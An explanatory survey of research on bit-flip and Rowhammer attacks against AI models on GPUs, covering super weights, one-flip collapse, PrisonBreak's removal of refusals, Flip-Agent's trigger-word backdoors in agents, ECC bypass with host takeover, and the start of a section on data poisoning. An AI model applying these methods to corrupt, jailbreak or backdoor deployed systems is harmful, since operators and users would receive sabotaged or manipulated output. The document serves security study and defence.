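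Most of a model's work consists of multiplying activations, the numbers that flow through it while it processes a text, by weights and adding up the results. If a flipped bit changes a weight by Δw and that weight multiplies an activation x, the layer's output changes by x × Δw. The same flip therefore changes the output 1,000 times as much when the activation is 1,000 times larger.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, checked this on three single-bit failures in three models with 8-bit weights. They measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. One flip raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.18 to about 21,800. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so it was predicting little better than chance. In all three models, the flipped weight multiplied an activation among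 the most extreme 0.3% of the layer's inputs. Three cases are not many, but they fit what other researchers have found about extreme activations.

### Super weights and massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations, which they call massive, are far larger than all the others. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produces about 40,000 activations at the output of a layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median size is 0.2. The massive activations appear in the same positions whatever the text is about, usually at its first token.

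When the researchers set these four numbers to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, and its perplexity became too large to record. When they instead replaced each number with its own average over many texts, neither measure changed. The massive activations therefore carry almost no information about the text and work as constants that the later layers depend on.

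A language model can depend heavily on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Setting 7,000 other very large weights to zero, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They call a weight with this disproportionate effect a super weight, and found between one and six in each model they examined.

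Removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by three quarters. Restoring the activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. The damaged model gave more probability to common words with little meaning. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%.

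In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) later removed the published super weights from five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from under 10 to 42,024. They also removed the largest weights from five other models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that not all language models have this weakness. Their evidence does not establish that, because the second test may have removed the wrong weights. Yu and colleagues had already reported that super weights need not be the largest.

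Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve models by training only their 100 to 8,192 largest weights, including super weights, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same part of the model improved it slightly, so the weights that can wreck a model are evidently not good ones to train.

### Where the giant numbers come from

Research in 2026 has traced how the massive activations arise, mostly in the Llama and Qwen families.

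The chain starts with attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier tokens. Every later token averages over itself and the tokens before it, which evens out differences. The first token can attend only to itself, so its numbers stay more varied. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it. That token then received the heavy attention that normally goes to the first token.

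Next comes the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. It multiplies two different weighted sums of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, showed that for the few affected outputs the result is roughly

output ≈ λ × (s · h)²

where h is the token's list of numbers, s is one particular direction and λ is a very large factor. The first token points along s, and most other tokens don't. The block's last step, the down-projection, then passes the result into a few fixed positions. In Llama-2-7B, the internal unit that Li and colleagues identified feeds exactly the weight that Yu and colleagues had listed as that model's super weight, although the two groups were investigating different questions.

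The giant number persists because each block adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. Blocks in the middle of the model add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those positions, and one or a few blocks near the end cancel the giant number by adding an equally large one of opposite sign. Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the token's list of numbers to a standard magnitude. If one entry is enormous, this shrinks the others almost to zero, so the block receives nearly the same list every time. The later layers have learned to use that list as a fixed reference. If a flip changes the weight that produces it, they all receive an input that never occurred in training.

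Other work from 2026 narrows down the source further. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces it to one layer, where certain weights are unusually large and point in similar directions. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single number in the input to one feed-forward block determines whether the massive activation appears. The pattern extends to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these sub-networks are pivotal.

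None of this seems to be an inevitable result of size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model with 1.4 billion weights whose developers used a different training algorithm and avoided the usual extreme values.

### One flip in seven models

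*SBFA*, from September 2025, gives the broadest evidence that a single flip is enough to ruin a model. It covers seven models, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and SST-2 consists of short texts to classify as positive or negative. The attack counts as a success if accuracy falls below the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2.

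With BF16 weights, one bit flip was enough to reduce every model's accuracy to zero on both tests. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so a score of zero suggests that the damaged models no longer gave usable answers.

Converting the models to 8-bit integers leaves some small tables of weights in floating point, so the paper tested the 8-bit versions both with and without letting the attack change those tables. When it could change them, one flip again succeeded in all 14 cases. When it could change only the integers, one flip succeeded in 11 cases, and the other three took three to seven flips.

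*SBFA* also counted critical bits, meaning those that could each push accuracy below guessing alone. The counts for MMLU were:

| Model | Accuracy before, BF16 | Critical bits, BF16 | Critical bits, 8-bit version | Critical bits, integers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 53 | 62 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 38 | 4 | 2 |
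| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% | 52 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% | 22 | 22 | None |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 40 | 2 | 2 |

Each model's total number of weak points could be much higher than these counts. The search tested only the 100 most suspicious flips at a time, so no count could exceed 100, and it left out every flip that would take a weight outside its normal range.

The counts show no clear link with model size. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found smaller models more fragile, but it used a different file format and a different way of choosing bits.

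Critical bits tend to occur in clusters. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, many are in one early down-projection matrix, the kind of matrix where Yu and colleagues found super weights. When *SBFA* excluded that matrix from the search, it still found 18 critical bits, mostly in another early down-projection. In Gemma3-12B, the clusters are in the middle of the model. Super weights probably explain only some of these failures.

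The damage also extends to other tasks. Flips selected by the search for their effect on MMLU reduced two models' scores to zero on SST-2 and on a set of mathematical word problems. The same models' scores on easy science questions fell from 79% to 32% and from 83% to 41%.

The attacker in these experiments has full knowledge of the weights, and each reported result is the best of three runs. This is a reasonable way to show that a fatal bit exists, but it doesn't show how often a single run would find one. Accuracy after a flip was measured on only 100 questions, which hardly matters for a fall from 70% to zero. The small sample matters more in the weakest case, where seven flips reduced Gemma3-12B's accuracy on SST-2 to 43%, because a model that guessed could easily get that score.

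*SBFA* reports that one well-chosen bit flip reduced the accuracy of a model with 1.8 billion weights to zero on SST-2, while 500 flips from an earlier attack that changed only sign bits left the same model at 94%.

### How harmless is a random flip?

In *Cherry on Top*, Cui and Wang (2024) found that models of different families and sizes have a small group of very influential weights, while the vast majority have minimal effect. A random bit flip will therefore almost always land on a weight that hardly matters.

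Liu and Chen flipped each bit of a model's 8-bit weights with a probability of 3 in 10,000. In a small model, OPT-125M, this flipped roughly 200,000 bits per trial, judging by the model's size. The model still worked almost normally in most trials, and only 26 of 500 (about 5%) were catastrophic, which they define as a perplexity above 100.

They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models. Each trial flipped about 0.9 million to 15.7 million bits, but only 0.1% to 3.4% of the trials were catastrophic.

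These rates allow a rough estimate of how many bits in a model are fatal on their own. If there are *K* such bits, the chance that a trial hits at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^*K*. For Qwen2.5-7B, which failed in 3.4% of trials, *K* is about 115, out of some 52 billion bits. For Llama-2-7B, which failed once in 1,000 trials, it is about 3, though a single failure is thin evidence. The estimate assumes that single bits cause the failures, rather than many flips together. Liu and Chen traced some of the failures, but not all, to single bits. If the estimate is roughly right, the two fatal integer bits that *SBFA* found in Qwen2.5-7B were a small part of the total.

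Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, seem at first to contradict this, because they found far more harm per flip than Liu and Chen did. They made one random flip per trial in three models, on 13 tasks, and average accuracy fell by up to about five points. When the flips were in the weights, the largest loss was in writing short programs, where accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.4%.

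The number format probably accounts for much of the difference. Huang and colleagues used FP16, where they found that particular exponent bits cause most of the severe damage. One random flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit and multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. Integers have no exponent bits, so it is much safer to call random flips harmless in 8-bit integer weights than in floating-point ones. An average loss of five points can also come from many harmless flips and a few disastrous ones.

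In the same experiments, a DeepSeek model switched after some faults from English to Chinese, the other main language of its training data.

### Different inputs and related models

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a damaged model does. Wang and colleagues used five existing search methods to choose bits in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, with 64 bits per method in each model. They flipped one bit at a time in 8-bit weights and recorded the model's first output token for each of 1,140 MMLU questions.

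The results depended heavily on the search method. In Llama-2-7B, all 64 flips found by one method were nearly harmless, while 61 of the 64 found by another raised perplexity above 1,000. Of the second method's flips, 53 made the model give the same output to more than half of the questions, often just a line break or a blank space.

Accuracy partly hid this because Llama-2-7B scored only 47% before any flips. Even if it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing, it would lose slightly less than half of its accuracy. Counting only the flips that at least halve accuracy can therefore hardly detect its collapse, and makes Llama-2-7B look much more robust than Mistral-7B. Only one of those 64 flips met that threshold in Llama-2-7B, compared with 62 of 64 in Mistral-7B.

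By contrast, a third method found at least 14 flips in Llama-2-7B that reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth but pushed more than half of the answers towards the same output, usually "A". Operators who watch only accuracy might miss such a flip, but they could catch it by counting repeated answers.

Wang and colleagues then made the same flips in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Developers often build these by connecting an image-processing network to an existing language model and training the combination further. The researchers did not search again or use the new models' weights to choose the bits. With the second method, each of the 64 flips from Llama-2-7B reduced the accuracy of the models built on it by at least half, as did 62 or 63 of the 64 from Mistral-7B. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' observation that fine-tuning leaves super weights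 where they were. An attacker can therefore study a public language model and damage a different product built on it, if they can also flip the bit in that product's memory. Wang and colleagues changed the weights in software and did not test flipping bits in memory.

Gemma-2-2B and its relatives held up much better. Only one of the five methods found any flip that halved their accuracy, and at most 6 of its 64 flips did so. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma's extreme activations differ from those of the other models, but have not yet tested this.

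## Can a few flipped bits steer a model instead of breaking it?

Some bit-flip attacks keep the model working and change one thing about it, in most cases with 50 flips or fewer. They can cause a chosen wrong answer, a lasting change of behaviour, or a backdoor. These outcomes fall between general damage and open-ended control. By contrast, a flip that makes a model answer every question with a blank space gives the attacker no control over its output.

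### Two requirements at once

Steering a model is harder than breaking it, because the flips must produce one particular behaviour and leave nearly everything else unchanged, rather than just cause some large error. Bit flips offer only coarse control. Training adjusts billions of weights by small amounts, whereas one flip can move a 16-bit weight only to one of 16 other values. Flips also interact, and *PrisonBreak* reports that two flips that each help the attacker may stop helping when combined.

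*PrisonBreak* also tested a simpler version of the attack that neglects the second requirement by omitting the safeguards for the model's other abilities. This version lowered the models' accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the full version. It also removed refusals less often, in 67% of cases instead of 90%. Even the 67% is probably too high, because many of the replies just repeated the word "sure" and the automatic judge often counted them as harmful.

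Steering a model also takes more knowledge than breaking it. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) reduced ten models, four of them language models, to roughly the level of guessing. Their attacker knew the architecture but none of the weights, which was enough because many different flips could break a model. The attacks that steer language models all start from the exact weights of the victim's model or a closely related one.

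### A chosen wrong answer

Guo and colleagues made a model name William Henry Harrison as the first US president. They tested three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, and changed the answers to two questions at once, about the first president and the highest mountain, by flipping 3 to 14 bits.

Less plausible wrong answers took more flips. In Qwen3-8B, one flip was enough to make the model answer "Harrison", who really was a president, but an unrelated Japanese first name took eight. Changing both answers took 4 flips with plausible names and 32 with implausible ones. The implausible pair also did more damage to the model's math, leaving it able to solve 60% of a set of word problems, compared with 81% after the plausible pair.

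So the flips seem to promote answers that already had some probability, and adding new ones is difficult. This makes sense because a few flips contain little information, and the rest has to come from the model. Choosing 25 positions among the 128 billion bits of an 8-billion-weight model amounts to about 840 yes-or-no choices, or 105 bytes, which is roughly one sentence of text.

The targeted attack was meant to change two facts but evidently damaged the models' recall of many others, although Guo and colleagues describe the effect on unrelated questions as minor. Their main comparison gives no scores for the intact models, but it includes the same models after 50 flips from *PrisonBreak*. The 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 61% of trivia questions correctly after those flips and 36% after the targeted attack. Unless the *PrisonBreak* flips somehow improved the model's general knowledge,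 the targeted attack lowered its score by at least 25 points. The gaps for the other two models are about 20 points.

Guo and colleagues report no test of whether the flips would also work in a related model.

### Changes that affect every user

*PrisonBreak* covers ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Before the attack, the models complied with 9% of 159 harmful requests on average. After 5 to 25 bit flips, they complied with 80% to 98%, depending on the model. Size offered no protection, since the largest model complied most often. The type of safety training made a small difference. Models trained only on sample answers needed 5 to 20 flips, while those also trained on people's preferences between answers needed 13 to 25.

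The flips did not erase the model's tendency to refuse. In one model, an internal signal that earlier research had linked to refusal stayed almost as strong, even though the model now complied. *PrisonBreak* suggests that the flips may instead strengthen whatever makes the model respond.

Some flips carried over to models that the attacker had not examined:

| Flips chosen on | Flips made in | Shared pretraining? | Compliance before any flips | Compliance after |
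| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu3-8B, earlier training stage | Tulu3-8B, finished | Yes | 8% | 70% |
| Vicuna-7B, version 1.5 | Llama2-7B | Yes | 1% | 49% |
| Vicuna-7B, version 1.3 | Vicuna-7B, version 1.5 | No | 18% | 20% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Different architecture | 14% | 16% |

*PrisonBreak* describes the last two cases as poor transfer, but compared with the models' behaviour before any flips, almost nothing transferred. An attacker without the victim's exact weights therefore needs a model derived from the same pretraining run. Even then, steering works less well, whereas the most damaging flips that Wang, Larson and colleagues took from Llama-2-7B worked just as well in the vision-language models built on it.

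The attack makes another organisation's service produce harmful text for anyone who asks, until the operator reloads the weights. An attacker who only wanted the text would have little reason to flip bits, because someone who has a model's weights can already retrain a private copy until it stops refusing. *PrisonBreak* also tested the attack on real hardware, flipping bits in a graphics card's memory with error correction switched off, and reached success rates of 69% to 91% on five models.

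A second kind of lasting change affects when a model stops. A language model ends its answer by producing a special token. In mixture-of-experts models, a few of the sub-networks, or experts, are unusually active when the model produces this token. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made these experts run less often by flipping bits in the router, which picks the experts for each token. Many answers then continued to the limit of 1,024 tokens, and customers who pay by the token would pay for the full length.

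The attack used about three flips per expert, or very roughly 6 to 120 in total, and the results varied widely across the four models:

- Mixtral is the clearest success. With the larger set of flips, its answers on two classification tests became about 26 and 51 times as long, and its accuracy was 80% and 92%, compared with 84% and 81% before.
- In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy on one of those tests fell from 92% to 2% or less. The answers were very long, but the flips had mostly broken the model.
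- GPT-OSS gave answers up to 6.6 times as long. The published figures for flips match, in every entry, those for switching the same experts off in software. The flips may have disabled the experts completely, but the match leaves some doubt about whether these were separate measurements.

The study's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off rather than flipping bits. The same is true of its results for a coding agent, whose plans became several times longer. Lin and colleagues assume the attacker knows the weights. They did not flip bits in real memory or report whether the same flips work in related models. The attacker can make answers longer but can't influence their content.

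### Backdoors from a single bit

Most backdoors enter a model through its training data, but *TBT* (2019) planted one in an image classifier that was already in use by flipping bits in its weights. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method needs 84 flips for one small classifier. *Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues) extended the idea to attackers with only partial knowledge of the model, but describes it as harder than poisoning the data because of the set of bits that must flip.

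Two papers from 2025 reduced the number of flipped bits to one. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents OneFlip, an attack on image classifiers with 32-bit weights. On average, OneFlip produced the attacker's label for 99.6% of images that contained the trigger and lowered accuracy on other images by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports a 98.9% attack success rate for classifiers with integer weights.

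One flipped bit can steer a model because the attacker pairs it with a trigger, an input pattern designed to raise the activation that the changed weight multiplies. In an example from the OneFlip paper, the flip doubles a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image, that weight multiplies an activation of about 0.1, so the flip changes the result by less than 0.1 and the label stays the same. The trigger raises the activation to 10, which makes the product 15, large enough to decide the label. The attacker therefore needs the weights and a few sample images beforehand, and must later get the pattern into the classifier's input. Because the trigger is designed for one weight, it probably works best on that exact model.

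Steering a classifier is also easier than steering a language model, because a classifier picks from a fixed list of labels and the attacker only has to favour one.

Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, reversed the arrangement by training the backdoor into a small image classifier in advance and triggering it with a physical disturbance of the chip. The input image contains nothing suspicious, but the attacker needs access to the model before deployment and to the device afterwards.

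The nearest equivalent for language models is Flip-Agent, an attack described in *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It flips up to 50 bits so that an everyday word triggers a choice that benefits the attacker. For example, a shopping agent might recommend Adidas whenever someone asks for sneakers. The attack worked in 93% to 99% of cases when the word was in the user's request, and in 22% to 94% when the word appeared only in material that the agent processed along the way, such as a list of products. This may be because such material can be more than seven times as long as the request, so the trigger has less influence.

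In a separate test, the flips changed which of several similar tools the agent called, with success rates of 67% to 100%. The final answer usually stayed the same, so a user might never notice that the agent had sent the query to a different company. The attacker must know the weights and the agent's workflow. The study reports no test on real memory.

### On paper and on a chip

The one-bit results assume that an attacker can flip the chosen bit and no other. Attackers usually use Rowhammer, which exploits a fault in memory chips that lets repeated access to one row of cells flip bits in neighbouring rows. It also flips other weak cells in those rows, and their positions vary even between chips of the same make. Roy and colleagues argue that backdoors designed on paper often fail because the designer hasn't allowed for these extra flips, which can damage the model or weaken the backdoor.

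They tested OneFlip on three commercial memory modules. With VGG-16, a classifier that was 93% accurate when intact, the results were:

| Memory module | OneFlip: triggered images given the attacker's label | OneFlip: accuracy on ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 77% | 75% |
| B | 86% | 53% |
| C | 70% | 67% |

An operator would soon notice these drops in accuracy. With a smaller classifier, OneFlip performed well on module A, which had the fewest weak cells, but much worse on module C.

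ROBBIN, the attack that Roy and colleagues propose, treats every flip that a particular chip will produce as part of the change to the model. It achieved about 90% success on all three modules and kept accuracy above 83%. In models with 8-bit weights, this reliability took between 70 and 434 flips rather than one. The attack needs a map of the individual chip's weak cells as well as the model's weights. The comparison favours ROBBIN somewhat, because both methods used the same intense hammering and only ROBBIN was designed to account for it.

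Roy and colleagues also tested the trigger, a patch that covers about a tenth of the image, without flipping any bits. It already produced the attacker's label in 49% of cases for one classifier with 32-bit weights and 62% for the 8-bit version. The flips raised these figures to 90% and 95%, so roughly half or more of the apparent success came from the patch. These results don't show how strong the triggers in the original OneFlip experiments were on their own, but a backdoor's success rate is hard to interpret without this baseline.

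### What the attacker can still choose afterwards

The published attacks can be compared by what remains open once the flips are in place:

| Attack | Flips | Fixed by the flips | Still open afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues | 3 to 14, or 32 for implausible answers | Two wrong answers | Nothing |
| *PrisonBreak* | 5 to 25 | The model rarely refuses | Any user can make any request |
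| Lin and colleagues | Roughly 6 to 120 | Answers run on | Nothing |
| OneFlip | 1 on paper | One label, one trigger | When to show the trigger |
| Flip-Agent | Up to 50 | One trigger word, one brand or tool | Nothing, since users supply the word |

None of these attacks gives open-ended control. *PrisonBreak* allows the most freedom, but each new request goes through the ordinary chat window, and the model only returns text to whoever asked. Flip-Agent affects real actions, but the attacker must flip different bits in memory to switch to a third brand or tool.

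Flips might still allow more control than these studies found. Each study measured how well the flips produced an outcome chosen in advance, so it would probably miss a model that accepts new commands, even if a few flips could create one.

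## How hard is it to flip bits in a deployed model's memory?

To flip a bit in a running model, an attacker has to change memory that belongs to someone else's program. Researchers first did this on a discrete graphics processor in 2025, producing eight flips on one workstation card. A year later, some of the same researchers could produce more than 70,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of card and bypass the error correction that the manufacturer, NVIDIA, had recommended as protection. The processors that run the largest models use a different kind of memory, and nobody has yet published a successful attack of this kind on them.

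### How reading memory can change it

DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row dozens of times a second to recharge its cells. Reading from a row activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes their cells leak faster. In the effect known as Rowhammer, a program activates one row so often before the next refresh that a weak cell nearby loses its charge and its bit flips.

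Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) flipped bits on Intel and AMD computers with a program that only read from memory. An operating system normally keeps programs out of each other's data, but this attack, called Rowhammer, never accesses the data it corrupts, so it breaks no rule that the system enforces. Mutlu and Kim point out in their retrospective, *RowHammer*, that the flips also occur at predictable positions. An attacker can therefore find the weak cells in advance.

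Smaller memory cells have made bits easier to flip. Flipping a bit in older DDR3 memory took about 139,000 row activations between refreshes, while a more recent type of phone memory took only 4,800. Manufacturers have since added circuits that refresh the neighbours of frequently activated rows early, but attackers have bypassed these circuits in several generations of memory.

### Eight flips on a shared card

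AI models usually run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They expected GPUs to be harder to attack than ordinary processors because GPU memory responds up to four times more slowly, which limits how fast a program can activate rows, and refreshes those rows more often. NVIDIA also doesn't disclose where on the chips a given piece of data is stored. They tested four of the card's several hundred memory banks and found eight bits that flipped, at least one in each bank tested.

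The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim's model. Some cloud services make this possible by letting several customers take turns on one GPU, with everyone's data in the same memory. These customers need no special permissions. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) adds that a GPU with only one user is still exposed if it runs untrusted code, such as a package that a training script downloads.

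In the GPUHammer test, the attacker got the victim's weights placed over a weak memory cell and flipped the top exponent bit of one 16-bit weight. This cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points, to below 1%. In the best-known result, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 categories.

Eight flips are enough to ruin a model because damage to any of many different weights can do it. They are much less useful to an attacker who needs to flip particular bits. At the rate found on this card, about one bit in 500 million would flip, so a chosen bit would almost never be in a cell that can be flipped unless the attacker could control where the data was stored. *PrisonBreak* shows in a hardware test that an attacker can sometimes overcome this obstacle, at least with error correction off.

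### What error correction can repair

ECC, or error-correcting code, stores extra bits that let the memory detect or repair flips. Suppose a memory kept four copies of every bit, so that it stored 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111:

- After one flip, 0000 becomes 0001. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the memory restores it correctly.
- After two flips, 0011 is equally close to both. The memory can report an error but can't repair it.
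- After three flips, 0111 is closer to 1111. The memory "repairs" it to the wrong value and reports nothing unusual.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's workstation cards appear to add only one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. Any two valid blocks differ in at least four bits, so the memory can repair one flip per block and detect two. Three flips can make a block look like a different valid block with a single flip, and the memory then silently changes the data to match that other block.

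*GPUHammer* produced only single-bit flips, which ECC would have corrected. In July 2025 NVIDIA urged its customers to turn on system-level ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). On the A6000, this can slow AI work by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory (Lin and colleagues, on the attack's website). However, in *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

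AMD's cards use GDDR6 too. The company's bulletin, AMD's *GPUHammer*, also points customers to ECC.

### When the flip hits an address

A GPU's memory also contains page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. Each program has its own tables and can reach only the locations they list, which keeps one customer's program out of another's data. Each entry in a page table contains an address, much like the pointers in Dullien's linked list, and one flipped bit can make it refer to the wrong location. If that location holds another page table, the attacker's program can edit that table and give itself access to all of the card's memory.

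Three attacks achieved this in 2026: GPUBreach, also from Toronto; *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues; and GeForge. Wan, one of GeForge's developers, said in a talk that a single flip is enough for the attack (*GeForge*).

GPUBreach used this access to read secret keys from another program's cryptographic software and to copy the weights of a language model. It also changed one branch instruction in NVIDIA's standard mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of the models that ran on it from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed intact, so checking them would not have revealed the attack.

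All three attacks can then take over the host, the computer that contains the card. The main hardware barrier is the IOMMU, which restricts what parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the host only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because it corrupts data that the GPU is allowed to change and that NVIDIA's driver trusts. The attacker gains root access, meaning full control of the computer.

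Flipping a bit in a weight changes one model, and the attacker is limited to whatever the altered network does. A flip in a page table can give the attacker open-ended control without their knowing anything about the model. It also removes two of the main limits on attacks against weights. An attacker can copy secret weights if they can read all of the card's memory, and they aren't restricted to a handful of flips if they can write to all of it.

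### Getting past ECC

GPUThor, the Toronto group's most recent attack, produces far more flips than its predecessors. Lin and colleagues compare the rates on the A6000, with ECC off:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | Most serious result | Works with ECC on? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image classifiers | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | No |
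| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | Yes |

The other three cards had between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte, with the most on the RTX A5000. The paper's headline claim of 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks is based on comparing the A5000 with earlier results on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 150-fold over GDDRHammer and 7,000-fold over GPUHammer. The Next Web reports that a complete takeover would have taken 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's methods and now takes 1.1 minutes.

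With this many flips, some fall in the same block. Across the four cards, the team found 387 blocks with two flips, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two blocks with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the blocks with two flips and both blocks with three.

They found these blocks with ECC off and inferred what ECC would have done. They could test this directly only on the A6000, because they rented the other cards from a provider that offered no way to turn ECC on. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one stops every program on the card until someone resets the card, so an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for more than a fifth of the day. Within 18 hours, the card had recorded enough errors to qualify for replacement as defective.

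The team also took over the host with ECC on, in two ways:

- In one case, three flips fell in the same block and ECC changed the data to another wrong value. The program kept running, and the attack succeeded even with the IOMMU on.
- In the other, ECC detected a double flip, but the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program. The takeover needed less than one. This version works only with the IOMMU off, and it assumes that the attacker has already learned a particular address in the host's memory.

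Each attack took about four days to prepare, after which the first stage, gaining control of memory, took under two minutes. The attacker had sole use of the card throughout, so these tests show that an ordinary program can gain full control of the computer it runs on, but not that one cloud customer can attack another. The Next Web says the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000.

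### NVIDIA's response in 2026

When the GPUBreach team reported their attack in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid the team a $600 reward. NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August 2026 in response to GPUThor.

According to a summary of the notice by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer considers it sufficient by itself. It also tells customers to turn on the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update can't fully fix the problem, because the fault is in the hardware.

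Turning on the IOMMU would stop some of the published takeovers, but GPUBreach and the triple-flip version of GPUThor both work with it on. Monitoring has gaps too. Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that the card doesn't replace a faulty row when ECC miscorrects a triple flip. They recommend stronger error-correcting codes, or memory that counts how often a program activates each row, but both would probably require new hardware.

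### Which chips are vulnerable

GDDR6 cards vary widely in how susceptible they are to bit flips. The four in which GPUThor flipped bits are all workstation models, and Wan reports that GeForge also worked on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. GPUThor produced no flips in several other GDDR6 cards, including the A10, L4 and L40, although the team tested only one gigabyte of memory on each. Cards with the related memory types GDDR6X and GDDR7 have shown no flips, according to The Next Web.

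The largest models usually run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, whose high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked chips. The evidence on HBM is mostly reassuring so far. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30, which has an older version of HBM. The H100's memory also has error correction inside the chips, which probably hides single flips.

These results don't show that HBM is immune. Laboratory tests on bare HBM2 chips have produced Rowhammer flips after about 20,000 activations. The A100's ECC is broadly similar to the A6000's, so it could miscorrect a triple flip if an attacker could cause one. Failed attempts are also weak evidence of immunity because attack methods are improving quickly. In 2025 the best published attack on the A6000 produced 16 flips per gigabyte, and the 2026 attack produced more than 114,000 on the same model.

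## Why can a few hundred training documents plant a hidden behaviour?

A poisoner only has to supply training examples and, unlike someone who flips bits, doesn't need to share a graphics card with the victim. For the simple behaviours that researchers have tested, the number of poisoned examples usually matters much more than their share of the data, so hundreds of billions of ordinary tokens mostly don't protect a large model from a few bad documents. In some experiments, clean data even made the hidden behaviour stronger.

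### 250 documents at every size

Earlier research measured poison as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, and the amount would grow with the corpus. Souly and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs more documents when the model and its corpus are larger.

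They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. For each combination, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

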